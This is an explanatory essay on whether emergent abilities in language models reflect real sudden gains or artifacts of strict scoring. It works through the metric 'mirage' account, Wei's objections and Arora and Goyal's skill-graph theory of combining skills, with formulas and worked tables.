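# Do skill-combination theories explain emergent abilities, or is emergence a measurement artifact?

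## What emergent abilities are and what the two explanations claim

A language model is a neural network that predicts how a text continues. Developers have improved these models largely by adding parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the network), training text and computation. As they do, average prediction quality rises smoothly. On some tasks, though, every model below a certain size fails almost completely, while the models above it succeed. Researchers call abilities that appear this way emergent, and they disagree about whether the models really improve suddenly or the tests only make it look that way.

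Three-digit addition is the standard example of an emergent ability. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) lists it first among its examples. The scores come from *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), which introduced GPT-3 in eight sizes. Each model received 50 worked examples, then a question such as "What is 556 plus 497?", and scored a point only for the right number.

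| Parameters | Training compute (arithmetic operations) | Sums correct |
|---|---|---|
| 125 million | 2.3 × 10²⁰ | 0.15% |
| 350 million | 6.4 × 10²⁰ | 0.45% |
| 760 million | 1.4 × 10²¹ | 0.30% |
| 1.3 billion | 2.4 × 10²¹ | 0.55% |
| 2.7 billion | 4.8 × 10²¹ | 0.75% |
| 6.7 billion | 1.2 × 10²² | 0.90% |
| 13 billion | 2.3 × 10²² | 8.4% |
| 175 billion | 3.1 × 10²³ | 80.4% |

Wei and colleagues call an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it, so that nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller ones. In practice, lacking an ability means scoring about as well as chance, which is close to zero for addition and 25% for a question with four options. On MMLU, a four-option exam across 57 subjects, DeepMind's Gopher models stayed under 30% at every size below 6 billion parameters and reached 60% at 280 billion. Deciding whether a score is near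 chance or above it takes judgement. Two of the researchers sorted the 210 tasks of BIG-Bench, a crowd-sourced test suite, by hand and found no clear pattern in which kinds of task were emergent. Arithmetic, where the idea started, had a fairly low share of emergent tasks.

The definition has two parts, which Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo call sharpness and unpredictability in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023). Sharpness means that the score climbs from chance to well above it within a narrow range of model sizes. Unpredictability means that a forecaster who has only the small models' scores cannot tell where the climb will begin, or whether it will. Either can occur without the other. Water boils abruptly at a known temperature, and a score can rise gradually after a long flat stretch that gave no sign of the rise.

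The Word in Context test, which asks about the meaning of a word in its surroundings, shows how hard it is to predict what larger models will be able to do. With one example in the prompt, GPT-3 did no better than chance even at 175 billion parameters, and its developers suggested that its architecture or training objective might be at fault. Google's PaLM later beat chance at 540 billion parameters without the architectural change they had proposed. This was a failure of prediction whether PaLM's performance rose sharply or gradually with scale.

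The same ability can appear at different parameter counts in different model families. On 14 BIG-Bench tasks, a PaLM model with 62 billion parameters beat chance, while GPT-3 with 175 billion and Google's LaMDA with 137 billion did not. Wei and colleagues suspect that better training data is one reason.

### Loss, scaling laws and scores

Models read and write text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position the model gives a probability to every token that could come next. Training pushes up the probability of the token that actually follows, and the quantity it drives down is the cross-entropy loss, the average negative log probability of the actual next token:

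loss = −(1/T) · Σ log p(next token | the text so far)

Here T is the number of tokens. With natural logarithms, a token the model gave probability 0.9 adds about 0.1 to the sum, and one it gave probability 0.01 adds 4.6.

The log-likelihood of a particular answer comes from the same arithmetic. If a model writes 1053 as two tokens and gives them probabilities 0.5 and 0.2, the whole answer has probability 0.1 and log-likelihood −2.3. The log-likelihood can rise long before the model produces the answer.

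Some of the loss is unavoidable because text is inherently uncertain. Many words could follow "She opened the", so even a perfect predictor would have some loss there. Excess loss is the loss above this unavoidable amount. Any loss after "556 plus 497 equals" is excess, because only one continuation is right.

Scaling laws describe how loss falls with size. Arora and Goyal (2023), in *A Theory for Emergence of Complex Skills in Language Models*, quote the one for DeepMind's Chinchilla models, where N is the number of parameters and D the amount of training text:

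L(N, D) = 1.61 + 406.4 / N^0.34 + 410.7 / D^0.28

The constant 1.61 represents the inherent uncertainty, and the other two terms are excess loss. The middle term is about 0.35 at 1 billion parameters, 0.16 at 10 billion and 0.07 at 100 billion. It is a power law because each tenfold increase in size cuts it by the same factor, and it forms a straight line when plotted with logarithms on both axes.

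The loss can follow a regular curve even when addition scores jump, because it averages over all kinds of text and three-digit sums are a tiny part of that text. Performance on those sums can change quickly while barely affecting the average. In *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models*, Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues (2022) compare this to weather, where a single day is harder to forecast than a seasonal average. The averaging makes a jump possible but doesn't explain why one occurs.

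Most benchmarks use scores other than loss. Exact match gives 1 if the whole output equals the target and 0 otherwise, so a near miss such as 1052 scores the same as gibberish. Multiple-choice accuracy gives 1 if the model assigns its highest probability to the correct option. The Brier score uses the probabilities themselves. It is the sum, over all options, of the squared difference between the model's probability and the truth (1 for the correct option, 0 for the rest). Lower is better, and spreading probability evenly over four options gives 0.75.

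Log-likelihood and the Brier score are continuous, meaning that a small change in a model's probabilities produces a small change in the score. Exact match and multiple-choice accuracy are discontinuous on individual questions, so a small change in the probabilities can move the score from 0 to 1. For example, if a model gives the correct option 24%, one wrong option 26% and the other two 25% each, its accuracy on the question is 0 and its Brier score is about 0.77. Swapping the 24% and the 26% raises accuracy to 1 but lowers the Brier score only to about 0.73.

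The horizontal axis also affects how sudden an improvement looks. Developers increase model size by multiples. GPT-3's eight sizes, for example, run from 125 million to 175 billion parameters, and on an ordinary axis seven of them would crowd into the leftmost 8% of the plot. Researchers therefore plot against the logarithm of size, which gives every tenfold increase the same width, but this can make steady growth look like a sudden jump. Arora and Goyal make this point and prefer the phrase "slow emergence", since most tasks improve gradually as models and data grow.

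The addition scores support them surprisingly well. If accuracy were proportional to parameter count and reached 80.4% at 175 billion, it would be 0.6% at 1.3 billion, 1.2% at 2.7 billion, 3.1% at 6.7 billion and 6.0% at 13 billion. The real figures are 0.55%, 0.75%, 0.90% and 8.4%. Most of the famous bend disappears on a linear axis for parameter count. The step from 6.7 to 13 billion is still odd, because doubling the size multiplies the score by nine. This set of models also has nothing between 13 and 175 billion parameters, so its scores don't show the shape of the curve where most of the rise took place.

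### The two accounts

In the metric account, Schaeffer and colleagues argue that apparent jumps in ability come mainly from the researcher's choice of score. A model's probability of getting each token right improves smoothly and predictably with size. This improvement looks like a sudden jump when the score requires a whole string of correct tokens, or flips when one option overtakes another in probability. Small tests are a secondary cause, because a model that gets one sum in a thousand right will often score zero on a hundred questions and appear to have no ability. The account is compatible with large models adding better than small ones. It predicts that the jump will disappear if the same outputs are scored with a linear or continuous measure, or if the test has enough questions.

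According to the skill-combination account, apparently new abilities come from a model's growing success at using simpler skills together. To add 556 and 497, for example, a model must add single digits, carry, and write the results in the right order, and most tasks of interest also need several skills at once. In Arora and Goyal's version, a model becomes more competent at the simple skills as its loss falls, and competence at combining them follows closely, even for skills that never appeared together in the training text. The account does not require abilities to appear suddenly.

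The two explanations mostly address different questions. The metric account explains the shape of the curve when performance is plotted against scale. It assumes that loss falls smoothly, and doesn't explain why a model that predicts text should learn to add at all. The skill-combination account tries to explain why complex abilities arise, and Arora and Goyal's version also starts from the smooth fall in loss. Both could be right about addition. The component skills may improve gradually together, while exact-match accuracy stays near zero until nearly all of them are in place.

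The two explanations conflict only if the skill account predicts a threshold. Threshold skill-graph models predict one, because in them the ability to combine skills appears only once the links between skills reach a critical density. If language models work this way, a jump should remain after researchers switch to a continuous score, whereas under the metric account it should disappear. Evidence of smooth curves therefore counts against the threshold models but not against Arora and Goyal's theory.

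Wei and colleagues anticipated the metric argument. They warned that exact match can make gradual gains look like emergence, but called scores without partial credit "at best an incomplete explanation" because many multiple-choice tasks also show jumps. That reply is weaker than it looks, since multiple-choice accuracy also gives no partial credit on a question.

### Model size and training time

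"Sudden" can also describe either a change across separate models or a change during one model's training. Each row in the GPT-3 table is a separate model, measured after its training had ended. Researchers can instead test a single model at checkpoints, which are copies saved at successive points in training. Ganguli and colleagues note that small networks learning algorithmic tasks sometimes show similarly abrupt gains partway through training, a phenomenon known as grokking.

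Evidence about how an ability changes with model size does not automatically apply to how it changes during training, or vice versa. All eight GPT-3 models trained on 300 billion tokens. If every model learned addition abruptly, and larger models did so earlier, a model that needed 400 billion tokens would finish training with a score near zero, while one that needed 200 billion would finish with a high score. The table would then show a jump across sizes caused by a jump during training. But the 175-billion-parameter model could also have climbed steadily to 80%, and final scores cannot show which happened.

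*Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) combines the two axes by redefining "emergent". Under this definition, an ability is emergent if models with higher pre-training loss lack it and models with lower loss have it, whether the lower loss came from more parameters or longer training. This definition fits the PaLM cases above better than one based on size. It also changes what counts as a prediction, because a forecaster who knows the loss at which an ability appears can use a scaling law to estimate when a model will reach that loss.

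Training results also depend on chance, because each run starts from random initial weights. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) trained many copies of small models that differed only in their random seed and found that the results fell into separate clusters, even under a continuous score. Published scaling curves usually use only one run per model size, so a curve may jump because one run happened to succeed and another happened to fail.

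*Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci, 2025), a survey later revised to include papers from 2026, describes the debate over whether emergent abilities really exist as ongoing. Berti and colleagues doubt that better scoring methods remove every jump. Part of their objection to Schaeffer and colleagues is that a rise from about 10% to nearly 100% can look smooth when accuracy is also plotted on a logarithmic scale, but they still count it as a jump. However, the survey also reports that Sun and Wang re-analysed several thousand models from a public leaderboard and found no sharp transition with size on any of twelve benchmarks. The two findings may not contradict each other, because Sun and Wang pooled models with different designs and training data, which could blur a jump that exists within each model family.

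The survey prefers to settle the question inside the network, by finding a mechanism that produces the ability and checking that interfering with it changes the behaviour. This standard comes from *Large Language Models and Emergence* (2025), which approaches the subject from the science of complex systems. According to the survey, most of the 137 abilities it counts in Wei and colleagues' catalogue have not been tested against this standard.

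## How a scoring rule can turn steady improvement into a jump

The metric account is based on a short derivation and a set of experiments, both from Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo's 2023 paper. The derivation assumes that loss falls smoothly as models grow. It introduces no abrupt change, yet it produces a curve that resembles GPT-3's addition scores.

### From loss to exact match

Suppose that, within one family of models, the loss on each token of a correct answer falls as a power law in the number of parameters N:

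loss = (N/c)^α

The constants c and α set how fast the loss falls, and α is negative. Schaeffer and colleagues chose this formula for illustration, and their argument doesn't depend on it holding exactly. The formula leaves out the unavoidable part of the loss, which is zero for arithmetic.

Reversing the logarithm in the loss recovers p, the probability that the model gives to the right token:

p = exp(−loss) = exp(−(N/c)^α)

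Under exact match, an answer of L tokens earns its point only if all L are right. If errors on different tokens are independent, the probabilities multiply:

exact match ≈ p^L

Schaeffer and colleagues compare this with token edit distance, the smallest number of tokens that someone would have to add, delete or replace to turn the model's answer into the correct one. Each of the L tokens is wrong with probability 1 − p, so on average:

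edit distance ≈ L(1 − p)

The true figure is slightly higher because models also write answers of the wrong length. Edit distance falls in a straight line as p rises, but p^L stays close to zero until p is fairly high.

The table below shows an example with a five-token answer. Its first column is based on made-up constants. The loss is 1 per token at 1 billion parameters and falls tenfold with every hundredfold increase in model size.

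| Parameters | Chance that a token is right (p) | Exact match (p⁵) | Edit distance, 5(1 − p) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 billion | 0.3 | 0.0024 | 3.5 |
| 2.1 billion | 0.5 | 0.03 | 2.5 |
| 20 billion | 0.8 | 0.33 | 1.0 |
| 90 billion | 0.9 | 0.59 | 0.5 |
| 9,900 billion | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.05 |

Between 2 and 20 billion parameters, exact match rises from 3% to 33%, while the average number of wrong tokens per answer falls from 2.5 to 1. The exact-match scores of the two smallest models alone would give little reason to expect the third model's score.

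In a 2024 interview with the news site AIhub, Miranda argued that accuracy should jump even for one-token answers, because p is itself an exponential function of the loss, and that longer answers make the jump worse. The formula only partly supports this. Multiplying the loss by L has the same effect as increasing c, so on a logarithmic axis the five-token curve is the one-token curve shifted to the right, in this example by a factor of 25 in model size. It is no steeper at its steepest point. A longer answer mostly changes which part of the curve existing models fall on. They are on the upper slope for one-token answers, while for five-token answers their range includes the long flat stretch at the bottom.

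### Why small tests record zero

Exact match also requires a much larger test. At p = 0.3, a model gets a five-token answer right about once in 410 attempts. It would score zero on a 100-question test 78% of the time, and a researcher would need about 1,230 questions to have a 95% chance of seeing one right answer. Edit distance provides more information from the same 100 answers because it gives credit for individual tokens, and about 150 of the 500 tokens would be right. Schaeffer and colleagues call the smallest difference a test can register its resolution, which for exact match is 1 divided by the number of questions.

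Hu, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation*, measured smaller success rates by asking each question many times instead of writing more questions. Their method, PassUntil, samples answers until one or two pass, up to about 100,000 attempts, then divides the passes by the attempts. They trained models of 30 million to 2.4 billion parameters and found success rates near 1 in 100,000, which an ordinary test would record as zero. The success rates rose steadily with model size.

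Hu and colleagues' results also fitted the derivation on three tasks: writing code, guessing films from emoji and working out dates. If exact match equals p^L, then log(−log(accuracy)) plotted against log N should form a straight line, and it did. Using models of up to 1.5 billion parameters, they predicted that the 2.4-billion-parameter model would solve 5.987% of the problems in HumanEval, a coding benchmark, and it solved 5.990%. But that model was only 1.6 times the size of the largest one used for the prediction, and the forecast for the emoji task was off by about a fifth (0.31% predicted, 0.26% actual). The method also doesn't work for multiple-choice questions, where random guessing succeeds a quarter of the time and hides small gains.

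### Rescoring GPT-3's arithmetic

Schaeffer and colleagues first tested the account on arithmetic. They used the four GPT-3 models that OpenAI then offered to outsiders, which had 350 million, 1.3 billion, 6.7 billion and 175 billion parameters. They gave each model two worked examples and asked it to multiply two-digit numbers or add four-digit numbers. Under exact match, both tasks showed the familiar jump when the answer had four or five digits. When they scored the same outputs by edit distance, the scores improved steadily instead. Because the outputs were the same, the jump under exact match is not by itself evidence that the models changed abruptly.

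However, the smooth curve is weaker evidence than it looks because it has only four points. None of them falls between 6.7 and 175 billion parameters, where nearly all of the improvement in GPT-3's three-digit addition scores occurred. The curve could therefore look smooth even if performance rose abruptly somewhere in that gap.

Schaeffer and colleagues also kept exact match and generated more questions. All four models now scored above chance on both tasks, and accuracy fell roughly geometrically as answers got longer, which is what p^L predicts. This is probably the more informative result, because the small models showed some ability even under the strict score. The researchers don't say how many questions they added, so a reader can't tell how fine the resolution was.

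### Jumps across BIG-Bench

Other models with reported jumps, such as PaLM and Gopher, were closed to outside researchers. For these Schaeffer and colleagues turned to published BIG-Bench results and asked whether jumps went with particular tasks or with particular scores. They searched for jumps with a measure that BIG-Bench's developers had devised:

emergence score = (highest score − lowest score) / √(median squared step between neighbouring sizes)

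The result is negative if the best score comes from a smaller model than the worst score does. The measure is large when most steps are tiny and a few are huge. GPT-3's three-digit addition scores span 80.25 percentage points with a typical step of 0.25, so the measure is 321. If the scores rose in equal steps over the same eight model sizes, it would be 7.

Of BIG-Bench's 39 preferred scores, at most five showed any sign of emergence. Because a high value only suggests emergence, Schaeffer and colleagues also used a list that Wei had compiled by hand, *137 emergent abilities of large language models* (2022), which includes 67 BIG-Bench tasks. Here jumps appeared under only four of the 39 scores, and exact match and multiple-choice accuracy accounted for more than 92% of them. (A Stanford news article from May 2023 gives a different count, with no emergence under 25 of 29 scores.)

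The meta-analysis doesn't compare the 92% figure with the share of all BIG-Bench tasks that use one of those two scores. If most do, then most jumps would appear under them whatever the cause. Rescoring the same outputs avoids this problem, and Schaeffer and colleagues could do that for Google's LaMDA models, whose outputs BIG-Bench had published. When they took the tasks on which LaMDA's multiple-choice accuracy jumped and computed the Brier score instead, the jumps disappeared.

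"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" also warns that some reported jumps may be due to chance. BIG-Bench has at least 220 tasks, around 40 scores per task and around 10 model families, which makes about 88,000 combinations (the paper says about a million). A few of these would probably show a jump through noise alone.

### Producing jumps in vision networks

If a strict score can create a jump, it should be able to create one in a field where nobody had reported one. Schaeffer and colleagues knew of no abrupt gains in computer vision, so they tried to produce some there with strict scoring.

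Schaeffer et al. (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, trained small autoencoders, networks that compress an image and then rebuild it, on CIFAR100, a standard set of photographs. The average squared error of the rebuilt images fell smoothly as the networks grew. They also defined a new score, the share of images whose error fell below a fixed cutoff. With certain cutoffs, this score stayed near zero and then shot up. Boaz Barak (2023), in *Emergent abilities and grokking*, describes the same effect with an athlete in training. The height she can jump increases gradually, but her chance of clearing a one-metre hurdle rises from almost zero to near certainty in a short time.

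Two further experiments used scoring that was closer to exact match. Networks that classified handwritten characters improved gradually when each image was scored separately, but the improvement became a jump when Schaeffer and colleagues gave credit only if a network classified every image in a group correctly. The same happened with a different kind of network that classified handwritten digits.

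These experiments show that a scoring rule is enough to produce a jump, but not that scoring rules produced the jumps in language models. The researchers also picked the cutoffs and group sizes that gave the effect, whereas nobody chose exact-match scoring for addition in order to make GPT-3's scores jump.

### How well the derivation fits real tests

Schaeffer and colleagues concede in a footnote that token errors are not independent, but they assume independence because the resulting curves resemble the published ones. Multiplying the probabilities is valid for a single question if each one is the chance of getting a token right after all the earlier ones were right. The error comes from using one value of p for a whole test. If p is 0.99 on half the questions and 0.2 on the other half, the average is about 0.6, and the formula predicts that a model will get 7% of five-token answers right.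 The true figure is 48%, because the model gets nearly all the easy questions right and nearly none of the hard ones. When questions vary in difficulty, accuracy therefore rises more gradually than p^L implies.

The formula can also be fitted to GPT-3's scores on three-digit sums. With an exponent α of −0.95, it gives 1.0%, 8.4% and 81% for the three largest models, whose real scores were 0.90%, 8.4% and 80.4%. The match is close, but it is easy to fit three points with two adjustable constants. The curve doesn't fit the smaller models at all. It predicts that the model with 2.7 billion parameters should get about 0.002% of sums right, but that model got 0.75%.

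Educated guessing might explain the difference. A model that gets the rough size of a sum right will sometimes hit the exact number by luck. The improvement could therefore have been steady all along, but hidden by lucky guesses in the small models' scores. Extending the trend of the six smallest models would have predicted a score of about 3% for the largest. If guessing isn't the explanation, the loss on these sums began to fall much faster at around 7 billion parameters, and no scoring rule caused that change.

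Hu and colleagues found other cases of this kind when they tested their models on eight BIG-Bench tasks that require a model to pick up a deliberately odd pattern from a few examples. On five of the tasks, success rates curved upward from the straight line that the derivation predicts. The other three had gaps in the data because the smallest models failed all 100,000 attempts. The five curves were smooth, so finer resolution had removed the apparent break, but a forecaster relying on the small models' scores would still have underestimated the larger models. Each task had only 20 questions, and none of the models exceeded 2.4 billion parameters.

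Multiple-choice tests raise a separate difficulty because a benchmark averages many questions. The score on each question flips from 0 to 1 at a single point, but the average jumps only if many questions flip at about the same model size. If the flips are spread evenly between 1 and 100 billion parameters (on a logarithmic axis), accuracy climbs steadily. A derivation that gives every question the same p makes them all flip together. On a real test, something about the model or the questions has to make the flips coincide, because the scoring rule can't.

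A multiple-choice score also depends on the probabilities of the wrong options. *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a four-option question where the correct option has probability 0.4. The model scores 1 if the remaining 0.6 is spread evenly and 0 if it all goes to one wrong option. The study followed individual questions across five model families and twelve benchmarks. On ARC Challenge, a set of school science questions, the log-likelihood of the correct answer had a correlation above 0.75 with training compute for about 90% of questions. That share fell to about 40% when the correct option's probability was divided by the total for all the options. Scoring by accuracy weakened the correlation further.

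This supports the idea that scoring makes progress harder to predict, but it also qualifies the LaMDA result. The Brier score also depends on the probabilities given to the wrong options, and Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues found that switching to it did not restore the lost predictability. Averaging over many questions doesn't solve the problem, because shifts in probability among the wrong options don't cancel out. A continuous score may therefore turn a jump into a smooth curve that is still hard to forecast. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* also reports a turning point on MMLU that remained under the Brier score, so a continuous score doesn't always remove the jump.

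### Wei's replies

Jason Wei (2023), in *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities*, accepts that some jumps become smooth under another score but doubts that this makes them unimportant. Someone who asks a chatbot for 15 + 23 wants 38. An answer of 37 may be closer than −2.591, but Wei sees little use in giving it partial credit and thinks any scheme for doing so would be arbitrary. Hu and colleagues raise a similar objection, that switching to a smoother score does not explain why exact match rises suddenly.

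Miranda answers that schools give partial credit. A pupil who forgets to carry a one still earns some marks, and nobody concludes that the pupil can't do arithmetic. The comparison is reasonable, but edit distance is a poor substitute for a teacher's marking because it doesn't take the working into account. It also doesn't reflect the size of an error. If the correct sum is 1053, then 1052 and 9053 are each one edit away, although the first is off by 1 and the second by 8,000.

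Much of this disagreement is about what the score is for. Exact match is the right score for deciding whether to rely on a model's sums, and for that purpose the change from 1% to 80% is real. But exact match is a poor guide to whether the model's internal workings changed abruptly, or to how well the next model will do. Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge in the published paper that the best score may depend on human preferences, and that they know of no research on whether human judgement of models also has a threshold.

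Wei agrees that a smooth substitute metric would be valuable if it could predict the score people care about, but in 2023 he had seen no substantial evidence that any could. His group had found that cross-entropy loss improved among small models whose task scores were flat, but they could not use this to predict when the scores would rise. Hu and colleagues' forecasts provide some evidence that such prediction is possible, but only for exact match on a few tasks and small models.

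Barak gives a reason why researchers may keep finding smooth measures only after the jump. A long piece of reasoning succeeds only if every step does, so its success rate can rise sharply even when each step improves gradually. Measuring the steps separately would show the gradual improvement, but researchers often can't break a complex task into simple, predictable parts until some model has solved it.

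Wei's most direct evidence against the metric account is that continuous scores also change suddenly on some tasks. On a BIG-Bench task that involves transliteration with the International Phonetic Alphabet, the cross-entropy loss has a large kink that breaks the earlier trend. The derivation can't explain this kink because it assumes that loss is smooth. Wei also shows partial-credit scores on BIG-Bench that rise sharply at the same model size as the strict score. These examples rule out the claim that scoring explains every case, but they don't show how common such tasks are.

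Wei also points to tasks on which performance gets worse over several model sizes and then rises sharply. Exact match can't create that shape from steady improvement, because p^L always rises when p rises. Multiple-choice accuracy might dip while the correct option's probability rises, if a wrong option's probability rises faster, but then the model really has shifted toward the wrong answer. He also cites chain-of-thought prompting, which asks a model to write out its reasoning before it answers. It makes small models worse and large models much better. Wei takes this as a sign of a qualitative change, because small models can't sustain a long chain of reasoning and their own faulty steps lead them astray.

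Wei's remaining replies concern how researchers plot the curves. He defends the usual logarithmic axis and notes that, even on an ordinary one, GPT-3's scores on a BIG-Bench test of mixed arithmetic (addition, subtraction and multiplication) turn upwards between 7 and 13 billion parameters. Others had argued that the curve would look smooth if researchers tested enough sizes in between. Wei grants that this may be true but thinks it changes little, because the small models' flat scores would still not predict the rise. He writes that some results can't be predicted even from models trained with half the compute, whereas OpenAI predicted some of GPT-4's losses from models trained with less than a thousandth of its compute. This argument supports the claim that emergent abilities are unpredictable more than the claim that they appear suddenly.

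Schaeffer and colleagues claim in their paper only that some of the emergent abilities reported so far appear to be mirages. This is a weaker claim than the title suggests, and it leaves open whether language models can have emergent abilities. They also accept that a real break in the scaling law could explain some jumps while scoring explains others. Schaeffer went further in a Stanford HAI news article, *AI's Ostensible Emergent Abilities Are a Mirage* (2023), where he attributed the mirage entirely to the choice of score and said of artificial general intelligence that "if it emerges, we should be able to see it coming". The experiments don't support that forecast, because the researchers rescored existing models, and a curve that looks smooth afterwards may still have been hard to predict.

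Schaeffer and colleagues do not rule out the skill-combination account. They discuss the hypothesis that language data consists of many discrete subtasks, that larger networks learn more of them, and that a network can do a complex task once it has learned all the subtasks involved. They call this hypothesis very interesting and say it deserves more study.

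## Why a random skill graph predicts gradual gains in combining skills

Arora and Goyal assume that loss falls smoothly, and they use a random graph to work out how quickly a model should improve at single skills and at combinations of skills.

### From loss to mistakes

The theory divides language into texts between a paragraph and a few pages long. Understanding a text takes k skills, which the theory treats as k random draws from a very large list. The skill graph has skills on one side and texts on the other, with a link from each text to every skill it requires.

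Arora and Goyal illustrate this with a sentence from the computer scientist Terry Winograd: "The city councilmen refused the demonstrators a permit because they feared violence." To see that "they" means the councilmen, a reader has to match pronouns to nouns, understand "because", and know something about permits and demonstrations. Another sentence with an ambiguous pronoun would describe a different situation, and the skills it needs besides matching pronouns to nouns would be different too. Arora and Goyal therefore treat the mix of skills as random.

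The theory measures understanding with multiple-choice questions, called cloze questions, that are added to the texts at test time. One for Winograd's sentence would ask who feared violence, the councilmen or the demonstrators. A model that gives each option a probability of one half has a loss of log 2, or about 0.69. All of it is excess loss, because a human reader has no doubt about the answer.

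Ordinary text doesn't contain these cloze questions, so the theory also has to connect a model's loss on them to its loss on ordinary text. Arora and Goyal assume that a model's average loss on the questions stays within about 10% of its excess loss on ordinary text. The idea is that a model that misreads a pronoun will also predict the nearby words badly.

This assumption explains how a small drop in total loss can accompany a large gain in ability. By the Chinchilla formula, a model with 10 billion parameters trained on 200 billion tokens has a loss of 2.05, of which 0.44 is excess. With ten times the parameters and ten times the text, the loss is 1.83. The total falls by 11%, but the excess halves to 0.22, and if mistakes are proportional to the excess, they halve too.

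### What the theorem guarantees

Competence on a skill is the model's success rate on the cloze questions of a random text that needs that skill, so a model can be 70% competent at resolving pronouns. Competence on a skill tuple, such as a pair, is its success rate on texts that need every skill in the tuple. When the model gets a text wrong, Arora and Goyal count the mistake against all k skills involved, even if only one caused it. This lets them avoid defining what a skill is or what combining skills means.

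A text counts as mistaken if the loss on its questions adds up to at least 1/2. If the average loss per text is δ, then at most 2δ of the texts can be mistaken. Call the mistaken share θ. The main result, Theorem 8, applies when

H(θ) < kθ · KL(βα‖α)

where

H(θ) = −θ log θ − (1 − θ) log(1 − θ)

KL(q‖α) = q log(q/α) + (1 − q) log((1 − q)/(1 − α))

Here α is the fraction of skills that the guarantee leaves out, and β is the maximum error rate on the remaining skills, as a multiple of the average error rate θ. If the inequality holds, then for at least a fraction 1 − α of the skills, the model is wrong on at most a fraction βθ of the texts that need the skill.

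The left side reflects the number of ways to choose the mistaken texts, and the right side reflects how unlikely random links are to concentrate those mistakes on a few skills. A fraction α of the skills should receive about a fraction α of the links from mistaken texts, and KL(βα‖α) grows as the actual share, βα, rises above that. When the right side is larger, the improbability outweighs the number of choices, so in almost every random graph, no choice of mistaken texts can concentrate mistakes on a few skills more than the theorem allows.

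For example, suppose each text needs eight skills (k = 8), the model errs on 10% of texts (θ = 0.1), and the guarantee may leave out a fifth of the skills (α = 0.2). The inequality holds for β just above 3.07, so at least 80% of skills have an error rate of about 31% or less. If the model errs on 5% of texts instead, this limit falls to about 16.5%.

Arora and Goyal warn against inferring the error rate on a skill from the average loss, because mistakes may cluster on certain skills. For example, a model that lacked 1.3% of the skills and failed every text that needed one of them would fail about 10% of texts. But if all skills are equally common, their error rates still average 10% however the mistakes cluster, so no more than a fifth of skills can have error rates above 50%. Because the links between skills and texts are random, the limit is tighter, and no more than a fifth can have error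 rates above 31%.

Texts that need more skills give a stronger guarantee. Raising k from 8 to 16 lowers the limit in the example from 31% to 24%, because mistakes on such texts are harder to concentrate in particular skills. Arora and Goyal infer that complex text should teach skills more effectively than simple text, provided loss falls equally fast on both.

### From single skills to combinations

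Corollary 13 applies the same theorem to pairs of skills. Shuffling the texts and joining them in twos gives double texts that each need 16 random skills, or eight random pairs. Treating each pair as a single skill gives a skill graph with k = 8, as before. A double text is mistaken if either half is, so the mistaken share can double. Halving the model's excess loss offsets this, and skill pairs then get the guarantee that single skills had before.

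The same argument works for larger sets of skills. The table gives the highest error rate that the theorem allows on 80% of single skills, pairs or sets of four, when each text needs eight skills.

| Mistaken texts (θ) | Single skills | Pairs | Sets of four |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 56% | 98% | no guarantee |
| 10% | 31% | 56% | 98% |
| 5% | 16.5% | 31% | 56% |
| 2.5% | 8.8% | 16.5% | 31% |

The excess loss halves from each row to the next. Under the Chinchilla formula, each halving requires about ten times the parameters and ten times the text, or roughly a hundred times the computation. Each halving also doubles the size of the skill set that a given guarantee covers.

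The table shows no jumps, which fits Arora and Goyal's preferred term, "slow emergence". Threshold skill-graph models use random graphs to produce jumps, but this proof uses randomness only to show that mistakes spread out. With these settings, the bound on the single-skill error rate first drops below 100% when θ is about 0.41. Arora and Goyal compare the point where their analysis begins to apply with the first signs of improvement on a task. But the model's actual error rate may have been falling long before the bound became informative.

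Averaging limits the error rates on combinations of skills more tightly than the corollary does. If a model makes mistakes on 5% of texts, the corollary allows error rates of up to 56% on most sets of four skills. But if all such sets are equally common, their error rates average 5%, so at most a fifth of them can exceed 25%. The average is the same for single skills, pairs and sets of four because the theory measures all of them on the same texts. Each text needs eight skills, so competence on one skill already means using it alongside seven others. The conclusion that a model improves at combining skills as fast as it improves at single skills therefore follows largely from how the theory defines competence, and it may not hold for a model that has practised its skills separately.

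### Combinations missing from the training text

Arora and Goyal also argue that a model must acquire skill combinations it has never seen. Their example has 10,000 skills and a model that became good at single skills after training on 10 billion tokens, about the amount used for GPT-2. Each tenfold increase in tokens, with a matching increase in model size, halves the excess loss, so three such increases, to 10 trillion tokens, reduce it to an eighth. The larger model should then handle most sets of eight skills as well as the smaller one handled single skills.

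There are about 2.5 × 10²⁷ ways to choose eight skills from 10,000. A training corpus of ten trillion tokens contains fewer than 10¹³ texts, and even if each text needed 20 skills, each would cover only about 126,000 sets of eight. The corpus can therefore include only a tiny fraction of the combinations. Children similarly use grammatical structures in combinations they have never heard, a puzzle linguists call the poverty of the stimulus.

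The counting argument shows that success on most combinations would require generalisation, but it doesn't explain how a model generalises. The proof gets generalisation from the scaling law, which describes loss on text the model hasn't seen. Nearly all of that text would also contain new combinations, so a model whose loss on it keeps falling must already be handling them. The proof also assumes that there are many more texts than skill sets, which is plausible if "texts" means everything people might write, but not if it means any existing corpus.

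### Where the assumptions are weak

The theory can handle skills that occur at different rates, and it predicts that models learn combinations of common skills sooner. It can also divide text into clusters, such as news, science and code. Within a cluster, however, it draws skills independently, while in real text some skills tend to occur together. A text that requires knowledge of probability often requires algebra and rarely requires the conventions of sonnets. If two skills almost never occur together, few texts require both, and a model can fail on all of those texts with little effect on its loss.

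The link between loss and cloze questions is also an assumption. To support it, Arora and Goyal prove that if the excess loss on a word is ε, there is a two-option question about that word that the model gets wrong with probability at most √(2ε). The question is artificial, asking which of two long lists contains the next word. Halving ε also lowers this limit by only 29%, whereas the doubling from single skills to pairs requires mistakes to halve. The questions can also differ from one model to the next, so the theory doesn't predict scores on a fixed benchmark.

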